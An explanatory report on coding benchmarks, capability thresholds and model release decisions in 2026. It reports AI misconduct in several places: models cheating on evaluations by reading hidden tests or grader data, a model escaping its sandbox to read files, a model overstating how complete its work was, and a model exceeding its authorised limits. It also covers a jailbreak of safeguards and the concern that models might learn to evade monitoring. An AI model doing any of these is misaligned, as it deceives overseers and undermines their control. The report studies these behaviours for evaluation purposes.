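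Astra's success rate also depended on the kind of task. It completed 41% of the tasks that involve local edits based on material such as images or recordings, but only 17.9% of those that require connected changes across a whole repository. Astra would probably succeed more often on both kinds of task in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that earlier agents had handled badly.

Long tasks make complete success harder still. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each, in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. The projects include database engines and programming-language interpreters. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 10.1% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 6.9%. Rates this low can occur even if no single step is very hard. An agent with a 75% chance of getting each step right would complete eight independent steps only about 10% of the time.

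Which measure to use depends on what happens to the code next. A patch that meets seven of nine requirements may save most of the work if a developer is going to finish the job, but it may be worthless if it goes straight into a product. Artificial Analysis moved towards the stricter measure in July 2026, when it stopped giving partial credit on its repository questions and required answers to meet every point in the rubric.

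The choice of measure can also change how far apart two models look. In the Alibaba results, the five models rank in the same order on both measures, but Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 3.8 points on criteria met and by 8.1 points on tasks completed in full.

### Unfamiliar company code

Most programmers work on private code that no model has seen in training, and their instructions are often vague. Specific Labs tried to reproduce those conditions in a benchmark that uses code it licensed from companies. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes one task, in which the agent has to fix a billing service that is issuing every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a price from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt whichever business they buy from. The agent has to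 find out how the existing code records all this and connect it to the tax service, and invoices must still go out when the service rejects an address.

Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the highest score in September, 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last of eight at 16.2%. These scores are far below the 80s and 90s that the same generation of models reached on older benchmarks, but they come from only ten tasks. Each agent attempted every task eight times, so Fable's lead over Astra is 31 successes to 27 out of 80. If Fable's score is used to estimate its success rate on new tasks, the standard error could be from 5 points, if all ten tasks were equally hard for it, to 15 points, if it always solved some and always failed the rest. Ten tasks can show that the work is hard for current agents, but they are too few to give a reliable success rate for company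 code in general.

Older evidence supports this. *FeatureBench* (Zhou et al., 2026) tested agents on building new features instead of fixing reported bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74.4% of SWE-bench tasks but succeeded on only 11.0% of FeatureBench tasks. Later models would do better, but the gap shows that a high score on short bug fixes is weak evidence about the success rate on larger jobs.

### Do scores at least put models in the right order?

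METR is careful to say that its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models. Its own data support that for large differences. It fitted time horizons to the same patches twice, once using the automated grades and once using the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainer review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
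| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 ranks first and 3.5 Sonnet last on both measures, although GPT-5 ties for last under review. The three models in the middle had similar test scores, and their order changes under review. The review figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. The exact order in the middle therefore means little, but GPT-5's fall from second place fits the reviewers' low opinion of its code quality.

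Endor Labs' four agents rank in the same order on function and on security. Deng and colleagues report that in Scale AI's first runs of SWE-bench Pro, in September 2025, GPT-5 narrowly led Claude Opus 4.1 on the public problems, 23.1% to 22.7%, but trailed it on the private commercial ones, 14.9% to 17.8%. Opus 4.1's lead on the commercial problems amounts to eight of 276 and could be luck.

Four models appear on both of the newer benchmarks built from private code and real user requests. On both, Astra scores highest of the four and Kimi K3 scores slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.6 is last of the four on the Alibaba benchmark but second on Real-SWE. The harness can also affect the order. When the Alibaba team moved a small Qwen model from the Qwen Code harness to OpenCode, the model's score on the repository tasks rose from 0.560 to 0.749, and the gap between it and Kimi K3 changed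 by up to 16.2 points.

A large lead on a well-run benchmark is decent evidence that a model will also be better at similar kinds of programming, but a lead of a few points is not. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how often the top-ranked model will succeed. This evidence comes from comparing results on different graded tests, and none of it measures how much work people get done with each model.

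### What changes when a person works with the agent

Some developers think benchmarks understate usefulness, because nobody has to accept an agent's first attempt in practice. Andrei Maxim, a programmer who uses Claude Code, told LeadDev that he gives the model a task, lets it run and then checks the result. Most benchmarks leave that process out. The agents in the Alibaba test couldn't ask the user a question or receive a correction. *sudo L7* (2026), whose 60 tasks come from very senior engineers, uses deliberately vague requests such as "Make this faster". A colleague would probably ask what was slow. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that continue an earlier conversation, because some harnesses can't resume a conversation.

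A simple calculation shows when an imperfect agent saves time. Suppose a task takes a developer T minutes alone, the agent succeeds with probability p, and giving it instructions and checking its work takes r minutes. If the developer starts again from scratch after a failure, then

expected time with the agent = r + (1 − p) × T

If a developer has to redo failed tasks from scratch, an agent saves time on average when instructing it and checking its work take less time than its success rate multiplied by the time the task takes by hand. For a one-hour task and the 33% adjusted acceptance rate from METR's study, that limit is about 20 minutes. Someone who relied on the 58% automated score would allow almost 35 minutes and could lose time on average. But if a failed patch still does half the job, leaving 30 minutes of work, the limit at 33% rises to 40 minutes. Partial success can matter more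 than the pass rate when a person is there to finish the work.

The calculation assumes that the developer notices every failure. Developers are most likely to miss patches that pass the tests but contain a bug, and METR's reviewers found some of those in every model's work. Checking also tends to take longer in a large or unfamiliar codebase, where an agent's help would otherwise be most welcome.

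In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of them. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them faster. The best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own, so the result surprised both METR and outside experts. METR now thinks the later finding about maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

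That trial tested tools that are now nearly two years old, and its participants already knew their code extremely well. METR's follow-up with later tools suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable. Many developers kept some tasks out of the experiment because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so leaving them out would make the tools look less useful than they are.

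## What can a coding score say about dangerous capability?

Developers' safety policies track coding skill because two of the dangers they cover depend on it. A cyberattacker has to find faults in software and write programs that exploit them. Building a new AI model consists largely of writing, running and debugging code, so models that code well could take over part of that work. In some economic models, automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

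Experts disagree about how likely this is. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, still recommends preparing now. It adds that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so the danger from automated research can arise before any customer has access.

### How the policies define the thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger protections or a halt. OpenAI's policy is the Preparedness Framework, and the OpenAI entries below come from version 2, published in April 2025. Anthropic's policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic sets its cyber tiers in a companion document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

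| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | **High:** removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | **Tier 1:** gives meaningful technical help with known techniques, but large operations still need people. **Tier 2:** runs whole operations alone, develops new techniques and adapts |
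| Automated AI research | **High:** as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. **Critical:** a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | **One threshold:** could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or dramatically speeds up AI progress |

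No threshold in the table is a pass rate, but coding benchmarks have served as evidence about them. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly for this purpose. Its framework at the time treated a model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. OpenAI warned then that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of that level, and that models had probably seen some of its tasks in training. In its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI wrote that evaluation results still inform its deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed results can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments a developer makes that a system is safe enough.

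An argument from a coding score to a threshold has three steps:

1. The score reflects the model's coding ability.
2. Coding ability carries over to the dangerous task.
3. The tests drew out what the model can do.

Broken tasks, contamination and answer lookup all weaken the first step. The other two need evidence of their own.

### Does coding skill carry over to cyberattack?

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives general and cyber results for three Anthropic models. Anthropic ran the cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off.

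| Measure | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index | 160.7 | 159.5 | 162.0 |
| OSS-Fuzz: trials in which the model found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top exploit grade | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147: trials with a working exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

OSS-Fuzz is an internal test in which the model looks for flaws in open-source software and tries to exploit them. The three models score about the same on the general index, with heavily overlapping error bars, and are equally good at finding flaws. But they differ widely in their ability to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

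The coding results don't predict Mythos 5's large lead over Opus 5 in writing exploits either. Opus 5 scored 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 44.5% for Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, although blocked requests may have lowered Fable 5's score. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes Opus 5's weakness at cyberattack partly to a lack of relevant training. Coding skill is probably necessary for writing exploits but not sufficient, and a developer's training choices can change exploit skill separately from coding skill.

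A direct test of exploit skill covers only part of an attack. The Firefox test gives the model crashes that an earlier model had already found, and runs without the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences. OSS-Fuzz gives the model no information about the flaw. Mythos 5.1 earned the top grade there on only 17 of roughly 830 entry points, or 2%. Anthropic placed the model in Tier 1, approaching Tier 2, because it completed more and more tasks alone but had not shown new offensive techniques.

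The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests that more closely resemble a full attack. They use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a long chain of steps. The trade publication R&D World collected AISI's 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| AISI test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level cyber tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
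| "The Last Ones" range, April | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| "The Last Ones" range, later test with a newer Mythos version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower" range, later test | 3 of 10 | – |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, since even the gap between 6 and 3 successes has a p-value of 0.37. But a threshold concerns whether a model can do something at all, which a few successes can show. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A real attacker may not get ten attempts, since a failed one can alert the defenders, but a 30% success rate on a full range is still much more worrying than 30% on a coding benchmark.

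Models with similar coding scores can also be assigned different risk levels, because companies define those levels differently. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 50.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Help Net Security reported in October that it had met OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, but Anthropic put the model's less restricted counterpart in the lower of the company's two tiers.

### Does it carry over to AI research?

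For Anthropic, METR tested Mythos 5.1 on AI research over ten business days before the September release. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of a public competition in training a small language model quickly. But it performed below expert level on two tests that need more judgement, one of open-ended research and one of conceptual argument.

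METR's explanation is that current models are especially strong where success has a clear measure and feedback is plentiful. Coding benchmarks supply both, since an agent can usually run the code and see what happens. METR suspects that feedback in much of real AI research is sparser and more expensive, so researchers need to predict which experiments are worth running. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed up researchers. METR also thought Anthropic might have trained the model on tasks resembling the speedrun, which would make that result a poor guide to other research.

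In daily use, Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 often presented guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, failed to check important claims and ignored some instructions. A coding benchmark would miss most of these faults because it grades the final code, not the agent's account of it.

However, a model can speed up researchers without replacing them. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, a forum post, argues that a lab trying to move faster has easier options than automating all of its research, so tests of autonomous research are weak evidence of how fast the lab is moving. Either replacement or acceleration can meet Anthropic's threshold.

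### How much faster is AI research going?

Estimates of the speed-up depend heavily on what people measure.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code per Anthropic engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the earlier level | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Anthropic staff's own productivity with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | About 4 times | METR suspects staff overestimated it |
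| Value of work among 349 technical workers surveyed by METR | 1.4 to 2 times (median) | Also self-reported |
| Anthropic's overall pace of progress with Mythos Preview | Less than 2 times | Outsiders can't check most of the evidence |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says the figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. METR's *Featured Research* page includes the survey and warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

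Part of the spread has a simple cause. If AI makes a share f of the research work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If coding takes up half of researchers' time and AI makes it eight times faster, research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. If coding took 80% of the time, the same eightfold gain would make research about 3.3 times as fast. A coding score gives some information about how much AI speeds up coding, but none about the share of research time spent coding, which is just as important. This calculation also leaves out the waiting time and computing power that experiments need.

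Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of progress. Its September system card reports no such doubling. The company bases this finding partly on internal measures of research speed and partly on its version of the capabilities index. On that index, Mythos 5.1 is above the older trend line by about the same margin as its recent predecessors. Anthropic interprets this as a single jump with Mythos Preview, followed by the old rate of improvement.

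The finding is reasonable but hard for others to verify, because Anthropic redacted many of the internal measures from the public version of its August risk report. Anthropic also says these measures lag behind events, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration. It rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before, citing saturated tests and early signs of possible acceleration.

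Outside reviewers have seen somewhat more. For Anthropic's February risk report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence. It also recommends reading the earlier version of its review, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

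Better public measures are hard to find. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR's timed trials have become unreliable, partly because developers who run several agents at once no longer have a clear time per task. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that capability benchmarks may not reflect real automation. They propose tracking quantities such as the share of research spending that goes to capital, which should rise if computers take over work that people used to do. They also want to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research and whether human oversight can keep pace, neither of which can be learned from coding scores.

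### Did the tests draw out what the model can do?

The third step depends on elicitation. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original benchmark, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% (8 to 85 of 300 tasks) depending on the harness. An evaluator who had tried only the weakest harness would have concluded that GPT-4 could barely do this kind of work. OpenAI therefore wanted to repeat its safety tests as outside harnesses improved, including after training had finished.

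The effect is smaller for newer models but hasn't disappeared. On ExploitBench, which counts how many of 16 stages of building an exploit a model completes, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 in a single uninterrupted attempt. When the harness prompted it to keep going after it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. On CoBench, Anthropic's internal research test, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, though staff found it somewhat more useful for research. Anthropic thinks it may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations within the same token budget.

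Safeguards can hide ability as well. Fable 5.1's filters triggered consistently on all the cyber tests, so its scores with fallback are nearly the same as Opus 4.8's and are almost no evidence of what Fable's own model can do. Those scores are the right ones for judging what the public can do with Fable while the safeguards hold, but an evaluator needs scores from the version without safeguards to judge what happens if somebody gets past them or steals the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use, which makes a low score weaker evidence of low ability.

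### Which way the errors point

Errors that would be harmless in a product comparison can be dangerous in a safety argument, depending on their direction.

| Source of error | Measured ability | Effect on a claim that the model is below a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests or misleading prompts | Too low | Makes the claim look safer than it is |
| Weak harness, short time limit or too few attempts | Too low | Makes the claim look safer than it is |
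| Refusals and safeguard fallback | Usually too low | Makes the claim look safer than it is |
| Tests that accept wrong solutions | Too high | Leaves a margin of safety |
| Training contamination | Too high | Leaves a margin of safety |
| Answer lookup | Too high for coding skill | Unclear, because looking up answers can be a sign of other skills |

A developer might want to rule out a danger because its model solves only 200 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 40%. OpenAI's February audit found flaws in 82 of the tasks. If all 200 successes came from the other 418, the model solved 48% of those. This might not matter to a buyer comparing two models, since strict tests lower both scores. But a developer that set its cutoff for danger at 45% would wrongly place the model below it.

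Overstated scores can also do harm, by leading a company to restrict a harmless model or convincing policymakers that progress is faster than it is. But a developer that mistakes a dangerous model for a safe one may release it without the protections it needs, and can't easily undo the release.

Lookup doesn't fit neatly into either group. Even if passing a test by looking up the answer shouldn't count as programming, the search may have taken initiative, persistence and a good understanding of the test environment, which all matter in an autonomous system. An external partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. If an evaluator only marks such a run as a failure, the score becomes a better measure of coding, but the evidence about risk is lost unless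 somebody reports the behaviour separately.

### Why a low score says more than a high one

A model that clearly lacks a skill can't do a dangerous task that requires it, but a model that has the skill may still lack something else the task needs. Anthropic applies this reasoning to CoBench, a test that gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and possibly much higher. It therefore treats Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model can't replace them, though a score above 85% would not prove that it could.

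A low score is stronger evidence that a model is harmless if dangerous models rarely score low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the test is hard enough that 80% of harmless models fail it.

- If only 5% of dangerous models would fail, a failure cuts the suspicion to 0.7%.
- If poor elicitation means that 40% of dangerous models would fail, a failure cuts it only to 5%.
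- If the test saturates, so that every dangerous model passes and 95% of harmless ones do too, a pass moves the suspicion from 10% to 10.5%.

Almost every model passes a saturated test, so the developer no longer sees the failures that used to reassure it and learns almost nothing from the passes.

Recent Claude models beat the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so the company stopped giving those tasks much weight in its threshold decisions and did not run them on Mythos 5.1. It also retired CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, because models had saturated it. One of the remaining tests is nearly saturated too. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 Firefox trials, so a better model could succeed in at most five more.

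As the tests saturate, developers rely more on staff impressions, internal measures and overall trends. These cover more of the real work than a benchmark does, but they are harder for outsiders to check, and most come from the developer's employees.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR set out to measure the model's 50% time horizon and ran into several of these problems. METR had access to the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning.

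METR (2026) found that Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. Sol's result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

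| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have seen a different rate.

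Only five of the task suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI describes an earlier case in which Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end of such an interval is fairly informative, but a safety argument depends on the upper end.

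Contamination may instead make the horizons too long. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that almost two thirds of the tasks METR took from one of its main collections pose some risk of contamination, and that models' training data contains solutions to about a third. Contamination would also raise success on some tasks and not on others, which a single fitted curve can't correct for.

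METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in version 2 of OpenAI's framework. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

The trend is evidence against the highest estimate, 270 hours. In the spring, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If its true horizon was close to 16 hours, a model at 270 hours would be about four doublings ahead, and recent estimates put the pace at roughly one doubling every three to four months. The lower two estimates don't imply such a jump. But this argument works only while the trend holds, and the self-improvement threshold is meant to detect when it stops holding. METR also took the other scores from the company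 whose model it was assessing.

METR treated Sol's cheating as a mildly reassuring sign about risk, because Sol misbehaved openly and OpenAI caught incidents through its monitoring and shared them with outsiders. METR says it could become more concerned if later models show far less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

METR takes no payment for these assessments, though companies give it access and computing credits, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

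## How are coding scores used to argue for releasing or restricting a model?

In 2026, developers kept several models from the public and sold others with restrictions. In June, a government order forced one developer to switch off its newest model. Most of the launch announcements included coding scores, but the scores are usually background in the documents that explain these decisions, and some of those documents omit them.

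### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but did not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access for defensive security work to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

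Anthropic states that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview doesn't stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it judged catastrophic risk to be low. It based the decision on what the model had done with real software. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws that the programs' developers didn't know about, nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

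Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skill to its strong coding and reasoning, and supports this explanation by citing the highest scores of any model on several coding benchmarks. A third-party summary of the system card lists 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time.

Even the benchmarks that Anthropic used to look for danger had little influence. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts, so Anthropic no longer considers the test informative. The model also beat the human thresholds on nearly all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, but Anthropic reported those scores only for comparison with older models. To judge whether the model could automate AI research, Anthropic relied mostly on its staff's experience. In a survey of 18 staff members,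 one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back, and it promised up to $100 million in usage credits to the organisations in the programme. Withholding a model as too capable to sell is also good publicity for the company that built it, but that does not show that the stated reason was insincere. The flaws were real, and the software's maintainers have patched the ones that Anthropic described in detail.

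### Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the June suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to vetted security partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough.

A high coding score was not what kept Mythos Preview from the public, since Fable 5 scored slightly higher, about 80% on SWE-bench Pro, and anybody could buy it. The safeguards had changed. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours trying to break them without finding a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short period of testing. Anthropic included the coding results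 to show customers what they would be paying for.

Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to put both models under export controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order covered every location outside the United States and every foreign national inside it. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

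A report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, prompted the order. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to the company told The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026) that Anthropic received no detailed concerns before the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

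Neither side used coding scores in its published arguments. They disagreed about what the bypass had unlocked and whether other models could already do the same.

### OpenAI's Critical models and the one it shelved

In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattack, its first model at that level, but still released it with limits on its cyber abilities. The rating covers the ability to find and exploit flaws, so Astra's coding scores could at most have supported it indirectly.

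OpenAI never released its next flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved it after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. That is a problem of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, and a different coding score would not have changed it. OpenAI was willing to sell very capable models in the same period. Customers can buy its cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra, which also met the Critical cyber threshold.

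In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which models had misbehaved during cyber evaluations, but it still released Fable 5.1.

### The restricted cyber models of November

In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and sold Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that passed its verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports coding scores for Fable, because anyone can use that skill, and cyber scores for Mythos. Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. On another cyber test, CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, scored 61%. Each company's score comes from its own set of tasks, so the 15-point gap is weak evidence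 of which model is the better attacker.

OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cyberattack and released both. According to TecAdmin, OpenAI gave them tighter safeguards, which it admits interfere with some legitimate security work. Google let cyber defenders try Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, before releasing it to everyone on 10 November.

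| Model | Decision | Main reason given | Part played by coding scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited access | Finds and exploits unknown flaws | Offered as an explanation of the cyber skill |
| Claude Fable 5 | General release | Safeguards now strong enough | Advertised the product |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US export controls for 18 days | A reported way round the safeguards | None |
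| GPT-6 Astra | Release with limits | Critical cyber rating | Indirect at most |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber | Vetted customers only | Cyber skill, and biology for Mythos | None stated |

People outside AI companies can't see most of the evidence behind decisions to release or restrict a model, so they tend to argue from public scores. Four arguments are common, and each can be sound only with premises that the score doesn't supply.

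### "The jump is so large that the model should be restricted"

Mythos Preview scored 24.4 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. This gain justifies a restriction only if it is real, it extends to a dangerous skill, and the new level of that skill is dangerous in itself, because a weak model may improve a lot and still be weak.

Answer lookup is the most obvious threat to the first of these premises. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the two being compared, lost 14.1 points on SWE-bench Pro when Cursor sealed the test environment, while Opus 4.6 lost less than one. If lookup inflated Mythos Preview's score as much as Opus 4.8's, its score without lookup would be about 63.7%, and its gain over Opus 4.6 would shrink from 24 points to 10. That gain would still be about four standard errors on 731 tasks, large enough to indicate a real improvement.

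The documented cheating includes two shortcuts that Mythos Preview found in Anthropic's research tasks and that no earlier model had used there. On one task, it moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. On another, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on it. Anthropic left those attempts out of the final scores, and people checked by hand every attempt that set a top score.

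The size of a jump also depends on where the measurement starts. Anthropic compared the recent rate of improvement on its capabilities index with the earlier rate, using three different dividing dates, and found that the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one. The error bars for Mythos Preview are also wide, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure its position on the index precisely.

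Anthropic could argue for restriction without the jump in coding scores, because it had the working exploits. In general, an argument for restricting a model based on its coding scores also needs results from testing the model on the dangerous task itself, with safeguards off. If coding scores alone were enough, far too many models would be restricted. Between September and November, Anthropic's score on FrontierCode 2.0 rose from 32.4% for Fable 5.1 to 49.1% for Fable 5.2, and hardly anybody would say that this alone should have stopped the release of Fable 5.2.

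Developers can benefit when people describe a jump in coding scores as frightening, since customers and investors may take it as a sign that the company is ahead. Campaigners for regulation can use the same scores to argue for restrictions. Competitors have an interest in calling the jump hype.

### "It is barely better than models already on sale"

A slightly better model should add little risk if the public already has one of nearly the same ability, and developers use a version of this reasoning. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model that Anthropic released in June, states that it "does not advance our capability frontier" relative to the company's stronger models. That is a sensible reason to spend less effort on a model, but Anthropic still ran a set of safety evaluations on it. They found very low alignment risk, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, so a model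 behind the frontier isn't safer in every respect.

A small gain in coding can come with a large gain in another ability. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many evaluations, but Mythos 5 is far better at writing exploits. Similar general scores did not make it safe to sell Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

Statistical noise can also weaken the case for caution by hiding a real gain in capability. A tester who finds no significant difference between two models has not shown that they are equal. Suppose a released model scores 65% on a 66-task benchmark and a new one scores 66%. The standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from −15 to +17 points. Even with 731 tasks and scores around 80%, the true gain behind a one-point difference could be anywhere from −3 to +5 points.

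Differences in elicitation can mislead in the same way. In one of Anthropic's research tasks, a model has to make a program run faster. In the standard harness, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up and Mythos Preview a 399-fold one, about twice as large. But Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold in an experimental harness, so an evaluator who compared Mythos Preview's result with the older model's best would have found no gain.

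Small steps also add up. If five releases each score 2 points above the last on Epoch AI's index, each looks like a minor change, but the fifth is 10 points above the starting model. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that is about two doublings of METR's time horizon. Comparing each release with a fixed reference model that went through a full risk assessment would prevent this. The argument then needs tests of the particular danger, with enough tasks to rule out a gain that matters and equally good harnesses for both models.

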